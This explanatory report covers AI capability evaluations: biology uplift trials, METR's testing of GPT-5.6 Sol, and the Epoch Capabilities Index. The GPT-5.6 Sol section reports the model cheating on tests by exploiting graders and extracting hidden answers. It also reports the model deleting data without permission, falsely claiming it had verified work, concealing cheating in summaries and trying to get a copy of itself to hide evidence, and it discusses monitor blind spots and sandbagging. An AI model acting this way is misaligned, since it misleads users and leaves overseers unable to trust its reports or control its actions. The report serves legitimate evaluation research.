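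Written tests may not show whether a model helps people do laboratory work, so researchers run randomised trials, in which chance decides who may use the model. They usually call the difference in performance between the groups "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) mostly avoids the word because "uplift" implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

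The best trial so far is by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and one of the two groups could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teaching beyond safety and a short course on using LLMs. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

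The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

This result doesn't rule out a benefit from the models, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models, but a modest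 one is quite possible.

One explanation for the weak result is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that basic laboratory skills take only days or weeks to learn, unlike the expert judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. Over half of the internet group taught themselves the cell-growing task, which supports this argument.

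Wrong advice from the models is another explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed one task using the participants' notebooks and conversations. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used the right materials with a suitable method. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was up to 41%, not 21%. The 29 may also have been the more able participants, in which case better advice would have helped the others less. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well show more uplift.

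Models help novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks, including SecureBio's written tests. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the comparison of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). A high score on SecureBio's tests is therefore good evidence that a model can help novices answer difficult questions, but much weaker evidence that it can help them in a laboratory.

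### Why a trial takes longer than eight days

Each participant in the Active Site trial had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. SecureBio's window for GPT-5.5 would allow only 64 hours, even at eight hours a day with no days off, and cell growth can't be sped up to meet a launch date. The organisers also had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. METR (2026) published lessons from a researcher who helped run the trial, which took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

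A trial without laboratory work can be short enough to fit into a release schedule. The developer Reflection gave novices five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, using either its unreleased model Beam or an existing one, Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had few participants and one extreme result. It also compared the models with each other, so it could not measure how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection acknowledges that the trial did not test laboratory skill, and it has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

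The METR researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any release, and using them to check what results on the quicker written tests mean. Most of the cost is fixed, so including several models in one trial is fairly cheap. Some of the models would be in use before the results arrived. The developer of a closed model could then strengthen its filters, and the added risk in the meantime might be tolerable. An open model is different because its developer can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

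## When a model cheats on the test: METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tested the model on its long software tasks. The estimated time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated, and METR did not trust any of these estimates.

### What OpenAI provided

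METR (2026) published a summary on 26 June that lists what it received from OpenAI:

- the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol
- a railfree version
- the model's raw chain of thought
- a guide for outside evaluators to setting up the Codex scaffold
- updated answers to key parts of a METR questionnaire.

Getting the final checkpoint avoided a problem that METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR first received an early checkpoint of that model and then a second one, which turned out to be final. A day after confirming that the second checkpoint was final, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results. METR had to collect its main results again and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days after the warning.

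The questionnaire covers things an evaluator can't observe, such as how the developer trained the model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR assumed these answers were true and did not verify them.

### What counts as cheating

METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold, but its summary does not give the rate.

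CAISI's definition of cheating focuses on the damage to the measurement. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, says a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. A model might find the answer in an online walkthrough (solution contamination) or satisfy the automatic checks without doing the task (grader gaming). On one of CAISI's cyber tests, at least 4.8% of the runs succeeded because the model crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

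UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed. Every model the institute checked for this behaviour tried to cheat on its cyber tests at least sometimes, and more capable models did not consistently try more often.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the institute's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. This seems to conflict with METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any earlier model. But the two organisations used different tasks, and METR's comparison may not include GPT-5.5, for which it had not published a time horizon. The institute could also read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning but not GPT-5.5's, so it may have missed more of GPT-5.5's attempts.

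METR thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can also change how often a model cheats. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves more than GPT-5.5 partly because it is more persistent, and found that the effect could be stronger when the model's standing instructions emphasised persistence. A cheating rate therefore applies to a model together with its scaffold and instructions.

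The model also misbehaved on ordinary work. OpenAI simulated the model's use on coding tasks from its own staff, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* calculates that in about one task in 400, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, the model wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not.

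### Three ways to score the same runs

Suppose a model attempts a long task six times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails twice and cheats twice. An evaluator can count the cheating runs as failures, count them as successes or drop them:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2 of 6, or 33% | About 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
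| Count as successes | 4 of 6, or 67% | Over 270 hours | Not stated |
| Drop | 2 of 4, or 50% | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |

The evaluator wants to know how often the model would have succeeded if it had not cheated. If q is the chance that a cheating run would have succeeded honestly, the expected success rate in the example is (2 + 2q)/6. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes q is 0, counting them as successes assumes q is 1, and dropping them assumes q is one half, the success rate in the honest runs.

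Under its standard rule, METR counts cheating as failure, which underestimates a model that could have done the work but found a shortcut first. Counting cheating as success can overestimate a model, because finding the expected answer in a hidden file is very weak evidence that the model could have written a program that takes a person 20 hours to write.

Dropping the runs in which a model cheated is fair only if the model cheats as often when an attempt is going well as when it is going badly. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the ones in which it was doing well, and its score is too high. Dropping runs also leaves no data for any task on which the model cheated every time. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, and the suite had few of those to begin with.

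Cheating had a much smaller effect on the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max result. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to search 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14, about 4% of the total. Scoring these as failures reduced the model's time horizon from 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The choice of scoring rule therefore changed the result by a factor of 1.4, compared with more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

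More frequent cheating explains part of this difference, and the shape of the curve METR fits to the results probably explains much of the rest. In METR's formula, raising the success rate at a given task length from 33% to 67% increases the log-odds of success by 1.39. With a slope of 0.4 per doubling of task length, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, the horizon grows by 1.39/0.4, or 3.5 doublings, to 11 times its length. With a steeper slope of 0.7, it would grow to only four times its length. Extra successes on the longest tasks also flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the horizon further.

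The two higher estimates are also far outside the range of the test. A horizon of 270 hours is at least nine times as long as any task in the suite. The upper bound of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

These results can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* ranked Mythos Preview higher because its horizon was at least 16 hours. That ranking holds only if cheating counts as failure, and even then the intervals overlap heavily. Under either of the other rules for handling cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks higher.

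A better solution is to fix the flawed task and run it again, if the evaluator still has access to the model. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing such loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the prompt and using AI tools to help people review transcripts. Clear rules will probably reduce cheating but not eliminate it. UK AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway.

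### What METR concluded without a reliable score

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It also did not believe that the model had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, the level above "High". METR made both judgments because other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, together with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

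METR does not specify in its summary which scores these were, but OpenAI's system card describes several relevant tests. In one, models had to debug 41 real problems from OpenAI's research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of them. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol had five hours and one graphics processor to improve a small open model, and it often reverted to a narrow set of strategies.

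These weaknesses are fairly good evidence against full automation, because a model that is unreliable at parts of a researcher's job is unlikely to manage all of it. But the evidence comes from the developer, and models can also cheat on these tests. In the second test, OpenAI used a language model to look for forbidden strategies and scored those attempts zero, the same rule that produced METR's lowest estimate.

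The trend is weaker evidence. In November 2025, METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that it was roughly on trend. It then made a deliberately aggressive projection that OpenAI's models might reach a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR had no reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol to compare with the trend, so it had to use the trend instead. This works for a typical new model but could miss an unusually capable one, which is one of the main things a pre-release test should catch.

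METR's conclusion was probably right anyway, since full automation would require a very large departure from the trend. METR also claimed less than OpenAI, which said that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached even the "High" level for self-improvement.

### What the chain of thought added

METR had already used a model's reasoning in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of that reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

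METR had less reasoning to read when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI provided a version with visible reasoning but did not guarantee that it would not keep METR's data, which is probably why METR read only 81 of that version's transcripts and none from its private tasks. METR's monitor flagged seven runs for possible sandbagging, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, so it could have missed some real sandbagging.

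UK AISI's results in the GPT-5.6 Sol system card show more clearly what the reasoning added. The institute gave the model machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets. In its chain of thought, the model often described its strategy as cheating, but it played this down or left it out when summarising its work for the user. In another set of tests, monitors that could read the reasoning were much better at detecting unwanted actions than monitors that saw only the actions, especially when the reasoning was raw rather than summarised.

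Reading the chain of thought is not enough to detect cheating, though. In the institute's cyber tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, decides how much to reason before each action, and it rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating. Asking the models afterwards did not work well either, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

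Earlier research by METR may help explain why only some of the cheating shows up in the model's reasoning. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise have answered. When a model had to reason to use a clue, its chain of thought almost always contained enough information for a monitor to notice that it had used one. An elaborate exploit is therefore likely to leave traces in the reasoning, but a model can switch off a check with one line of code and may not need to reason about it.

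GPT-5.6 Sol could do only limited hidden reasoning, though more than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Without writing out its reasoning, it could solve maths problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes, up from 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also tested whether the models could follow instructions about the style of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, because a model that can do this might be able to disguise its plans. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 1.3% of cases when the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

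### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can raise or lower a capability score. A model may sandbag, meaning it deliberately underperforms, or it may look for the program that grades its work, which is a first step in many kinds of cheating. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment. METR already believed that even GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise a METR task.

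OpenAI measures a broader behaviour that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. GPT-5.6 Sol did this fairly often in some tests, particularly those with impossible coding tasks, but very rarely in simulations built from real conversations and coding work. More realistic tests may therefore reduce metagaming.

Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without mentioning it. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that misunderstands a test's purpose may change its behaviour in ways the evaluator doesn't expect. In another sandbagging test, Apollo gave the model a reason to answer incorrectly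 and its accuracy did not fall, which is modest evidence that it was not hiding its abilities.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed the cheating and concealment in its own monitoring and told METR about them, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. Transformer was less reassured, because a model that cheats a lot and rarely mentions being tested might be hiding that it knows it is being tested.

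METR accepts part of this objection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary pre-release test can't determine whether they have, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

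*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report in December that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that is right, these models should be easier to score, but by METR's argument evaluators still need to check whether the cheating has stopped or become harder to see.

### The terms of the evaluation

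METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its summary before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check for confidential information and not judge its conclusions. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review, and that it could freely publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on public information.

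OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

This right mattered more than usual because METR's own test had failed to produce a usable score and its main conclusion depended partly on scores from OpenAI. If METR had concluded from non-public scores that the model was dangerous, OpenAI could have legally stopped it from saying so. There is no sign that OpenAI interfered, but readers have to rely on METR's word for that.

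METR had described almost identical terms in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report seven months earlier. METR supported both arrangements as a way to work out what an outside evaluation should contain without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

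## Putting different models on one scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR could not establish whether GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Claude Mythos Preview, even though both had attempted its long software tasks. Most pairs of restricted models have even fewer test results in common. METR expresses results in hours of human work, the UK AI Security Institute counts steps through a simulated network, and SecureBio grades written answers about viruses. Each evaluator has its own tasks and token budgets, and a restricted model may be tested by only one or two of them.

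The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, puts models on one scale by combining their scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. But it takes the scores as given, so a low score reduces a model's rating whether the model was weak or the tester gave it too few tokens.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

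The index uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The method estimates both the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every test. A model gets a high rating by doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if highly rated models do badly on it. Because each estimate depends on the other, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores together.

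Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. In one of Epoch AI's data sets, for example, GPT-5 mini had an ability of 142 and scored 78% on a set of competition maths problems but 19% on the harder FrontierMath.

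The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with ability. Two of Epoch AI's benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, raising ability from 140 to 150 increases the expected score from 39% to 59%. On the puzzles of ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same change increases it from 25% to 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating models whose ability is close to 145.4, but worse at separating models far from it, because they all score near 0% or 100%.

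To get a model's ability from a score s, turn the formula around:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

Suppose two restricted models have each taken one benchmark, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1. Dividing that by the slope gives about 10, and adding the difficulty gives A an ability of about 150. Model B scores 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 160. The logarithm of 0.50/0.50 is zero, so B's ability is 160, about ten points higher than A's despite the lower score.

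Now suppose that B's tester had used a smaller token budget, which cut B's score to 38%. The logarithm of 0.38/0.62 is about −0.5, so B's ability falls to 155. This halves B's lead over A, and a reader couldn't tell from the calculation that the budget was the cause.

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. It found that the best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. At 14 points a year, the five points that B lost equal about four months of progress.

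A model has many scores, and they never agree exactly, so the current method produces a range of plausible abilities for each model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes this method. Epoch AI reports the average and a 90% interval. GPT-5.6 Sol has an average of 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4), and Claude Fable 5 has an average of 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8). If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the chance that Fable 5 is more capable is only about 70%.

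A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. The researcher who now manages the index wrote in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* that Claude models systematically do better at software engineering than other models with similar general scores, and worse at maths. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for software, maths and cyber, which are more useful for judging a specific danger.

The index ranks models from Google DeepMind, which funded the underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Some of the company's safety researchers also helped write the paper. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index is an independent product, and its code is public.

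### Models with no benchmark in common

When Epoch AI launched the index, it promised comparisons even between models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. In the example above, A and B are comparable only if there is evidence that B's benchmark is 20 points harder than A's. Other models' scores provide that evidence.

Suppose an older model took both benchmarks. It scored 50% on A's benchmark, so its ability is 140. It scored 12% on B's, which puts its ability about 20 points below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is about 160. This calculation requires knowing the slope of B's benchmark. One model can't determine both the slope and the difficulty, so in practice linking the benchmarks requires at least two models of different ability.

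This link is weak because the older model scored so low on B's benchmark. If bad luck had cut its score from 12% to 7%, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would have risen from 160 to 166, and B's estimated ability would have risen by the same six points even though B's score had not changed. A drop from 50% to 45% would have raised the difficulty by only two points. A good link therefore needs several models that score in the middle range on both benchmarks, and testers who ran them the same way on each.

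Restricted models tend to be poorly linked to the other models in the index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models there, and notes that the typical model has been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. Anyone can test a public model and add new scores, but a restricted model has only the scores that its developer and a few partners publish. It is also often stronger than any model on general sale, so it may score close to 100% on the older benchmarks, while the older models that should provide the link score close to zero on the new ones.

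Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each benchmark's range. This rule excludes the least reliable estimates, but an estimate based on four scores can still be very uncertain.

### What the index showed about Mythos Preview

Epoch AI's list of general scores has Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.0 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, but no entry for Mythos Preview, which came out between them. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* says that when a model is missing, Epoch AI is most likely still trying to get more scores for it. Epoch AI did score Mythos Preview on its cyber index.

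For a general score, outsiders had to build their own scales. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, estimated scores of 186.6 for Mythos Preview and 177.0 for Opus 4.6 from the results that developers report for their own models. Epoch AI uses a different scale, on which Opus 4.6 has 155.0, but a rough conversion is possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 are 36.9 points apart on Donahue's scale and 13.2 apart on Epoch AI's. If the same ratio holds higher up, the 9.6-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is about 3.4 points on Epoch AI's scale, or three months of progress at 14 points a year. Anthropic had announced the two models two months apart, so on this measure Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of the trend.

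That conclusion is weakly supported. Donahue had ten scores for Mythos Preview, compared with 26 for Opus 4.6. Several of the ten were also close to the maximum, such as 93.9% on a set of software repairs, which makes it hard to tell how much stronger the model is.

They also came from Anthropic. Donahue found that scales built from developers' own scores and from independent ones differ by about 6 to 11 points, and that mixing the two gives unstable predictions. In earlier work on 180 pairs of scores, Donahue found that developers' results were about 1.1 percentage points higher than independent testers' results. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an extra 1.1 percentage points adds about half an index point to a model that scores 50%, and about two points to one that scores 94%. Exaggerated scores are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap. Which benchmarks developers report and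 how each scale is set probably matter more.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may selectively report flattering results. To offset this, it runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. If a model is restricted, both Epoch and the leaderboards need the developer's permission to test it.

Anthropic built its own version of the index and reported the results in the safety report for Mythos Preview. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code, took most of the roughly 300 models in its version from the public data, and added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

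Progress had sped up on Anthropic's own scale, but the size of the increase depended on which model the company treated as the start of the change. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Anthropic's report, gives both estimates. If the change began with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate is based on very few models. Anthropic warned that it had few benchmarks hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, and that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. Its next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend.

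Anthropic published a graph without the underlying numbers, so readers have had to estimate Mythos Preview's score. The blog post puts it at about 161, and Donahue puts it at about 190. The lower estimate is more plausible. In Donahue's reading, Anthropic's best model rose from about 118 in early 2024 to 190, an average of more than 30 points a year, which does not fit with a trend of 15.5 points a year until late 2025.

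Both authors then used an index to predict Mythos Preview's time horizon. Donahue predicted about 16 hours, using 14 earlier reasoning models that had both an ability score and a METR horizon. The blog post's estimate was 87 hours, based on the assumption that Mythos Preview represented 8.6 months of normal progress. METR later reported at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. This result counts against the 87-hour estimate but only weakly supports Donahue's method, because most predictions between 10 and 50 hours would also have been consistent with it. Donahue's other curves, fitted to a larger set of models, gave predictions of 8 to 27 hours. Naam's comparison of METR's tasks with real work used the same kind of conversion between index scores and time horizons.

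### How METR combines results

In an appendix to METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues present MCI, METR's own model for combining benchmarks, separately from the time horizons. METR's time horizon was already similar to Epoch AI's index and, as Lewis points out, their formulas are nearly the same. Where Epoch AI's formula uses ability and difficulty, METR's uses the logarithm of the model's time horizon and the logarithm of the human time, respectively.

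The main difference is that Epoch AI infers difficulty from how well models do, while METR bases it on how long tasks take humans. METR's results are therefore in a unit that people understand, but every new task needs a human time. METR also runs each model on the whole suite, so it needs no linking models. Epoch AI treats a whole benchmark as one item and can use scores that others have published, so it can rate a model without access to it.

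METR now relies on published and shared benchmark scores too. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access with visible reasoning and ran only a small number of its own tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it knew about earlier models and trends. A good way of combining scores is valuable here because nobody can weigh 212 numbers by eye, but it would not protect METR from an error that affected all of Anthropic's testing.

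### Conditions for a fair comparison

No formula can make two scores comparable if the tests behind them differed too much. Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 show how much each part of the test can matter:

| What should be the same | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The early Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 on the cyber index. The version that partners received was about four months of progress further on. |
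| Scaffold | OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 116 minutes in one of METR's systems and 119 in another. |
| Token budget | GPT-5.5 has an index score of 158.7. GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends more computing on each answer, has 161.7. |
| Number of runs | Mythos Preview's 3 completions in 10 attempts fit any true rate from 11% to 60%. |
| Safeguard setting | In a DNA screening test, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request with its filters on and 2.1% with them off. |
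| Cheating rule | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. |

Evaluators can misjudge the gap between models even when they use identical tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that no public model had. On cyber tests, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was much stronger than that checkpoint, and Mythos 5 was only modestly stronger than the partner version. If the same pattern holds for software tasks, METR's comparison overstates the improvement between the two finished models.

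The scaffold has a tiny effect in the table. When METR (2026) changed both its tasks and its software in January, it attributed most of the changes in its results to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and only a small share to the software. Newer models may be more sensitive to the scaffold.

**Token budget.** Three index points equal about two and a half months of progress, although the intervals for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap. The effect of the token budget also depends on the model. In the UK institute's cyber ranges, GPT-4o stopped improving long before 10 million tokens, whereas Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million. A low budget can therefore understate the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

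**Number of runs.** On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the difference between scores of 11% and 60% is 25 index points, or almost two years of progress. Ten attempts at a single task are far too few to place a model on the scale. Evaluators also need to count successes in the same way. OpenAI reports its own cyber ranges as "pass@16", meaning that a model passes if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts would pass 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). This does no harm if every model gets 16 attempts, because the benchmark is then placed on the index as an easier one, but it would badly distort the result if one model had 16 attempts and another had one.

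When a model's safeguards make it refuse benchmark questions, the index treats the refusals as very low ability. It changes a score of zero to 0.1% before fitting, which on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 would imply an ability 69 points below the benchmark's difficulty. The model's other scores would offset much of that, but its rating would still fall. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's newest Fable and Mythos are again the same model with different safeguards, so a low Fable score in biology or cybersecurity may reflect only the safeguards.

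When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The choice of rule for handling cheating makes the difference between a time horizon of 11 hours and one of 270, which is more than four and a half doublings, or about 23 points. On this rough conversion, the choice of rule would change the score by more than all the progress from GPT-5 to the best models of mid-2026.

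The cyber index is a good example of how to combine results from different sources. Epoch AI used only the UK institute's runs with 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, whose results had clearly stopped improving. OpenAI had changed the setup of its hacking challenges between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI treated the old and new versions as separate benchmarks. ExploitGym, a test of working exploits against real software, estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the required attack, so Epoch AI counted 65% as full marks. Epoch AI also checked with the security company Irregular, which confirmed that different developers' scores on one of its tests were comparable.

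This kind of checking is possible only when testers disclose what they did. Epoch AI could not confirm further details of XBOW's private test, but included the results anyway. Every published score for a restricted model should come with at least the six conditions in the table, because outsiders can't rerun the test to discover them.

### One scaffold for all models, or the best for each

Suppose models A and B take the same test in a simple common scaffold, and A scores 45% and B scores 40%. When each takes the test again in the scaffold its developer built for it, A scores 47% and B scores 60%. Both results are correct. A is better in the common scaffold, but B is more capable when each model is used with the tools built for it.

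A common scaffold isolates the model's contribution to the result. If METR used a new scaffold for every model, it could not tell how much of the growth in time horizons came from better scaffolds. A common scaffold also keeps the result from depending on which model received the most tuning. A developer may spend months on the scaffold for its own model, while an outside evaluator may have ten days to find one that works.

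But a common scaffold is not neutral. Its tools and instructions may happen to resemble what one model saw in training, and it may leave out something that another model depends on. WeirdML gives models no external tools, and it was the only one of four measures on which Epoch AI did not find that progress had accelerated. One explanation it offers is that developers have not recently focused their training on working without tools. If so, a test that holds the setup fixed can miss real improvements in what models do when they have tools. (Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it may have lacked the data to see a change.)

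Release decisions should usually give priority to results from the best scaffold. An attacker would use whatever worked best, so a model's failure in the common scaffold alone doesn't show that it is safe. Comparisons over time or between companies need the common scaffold. Epoch AI's general index mixes the two because it combines Epoch's own tests with leaderboards and developers' reports, so any benefit from a better scaffold is counted as part of the model's ability.

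When access is brief, a reasonable compromise is to run every task in the common scaffold and repeat only the hardest ones in the developer's own scaffold, with the same token budget. If the models rank in the same order both times, the choice of scaffold matters little for that comparison. If they don't, the evaluator should report both rankings rather than an average.

### Does capability have a scale?

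A rise from 150 to 155 is the same gain in capability as a rise from 155 to 160 only on an interval scale, where one unit always represents the same amount, as one degree Celsius does. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale, and that claims about whether progress is speeding up are therefore much weaker than they look.

Part of the argument is that the distances between models depend on the choice of S-shaped curve. Under the logistic formula with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% corresponds to one unit of ability, and going from 27% to 88% corresponds to three. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data just as well but would space the same models differently. Lewis regards this as a fairly minor problem because models' index scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with their rank order, so a different spacing would change the overall results little.

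A more serious assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and slope. If the shape can vary between benchmarks, the data determine only the order of the models, a result known as Mokken scaling. The stricter Rasch model uses only benchmarks with equal slopes and does produce true intervals. But these are intervals in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and doubling the odds of getting a maths question right may not correspond to any fixed improvement in mathematical ability.

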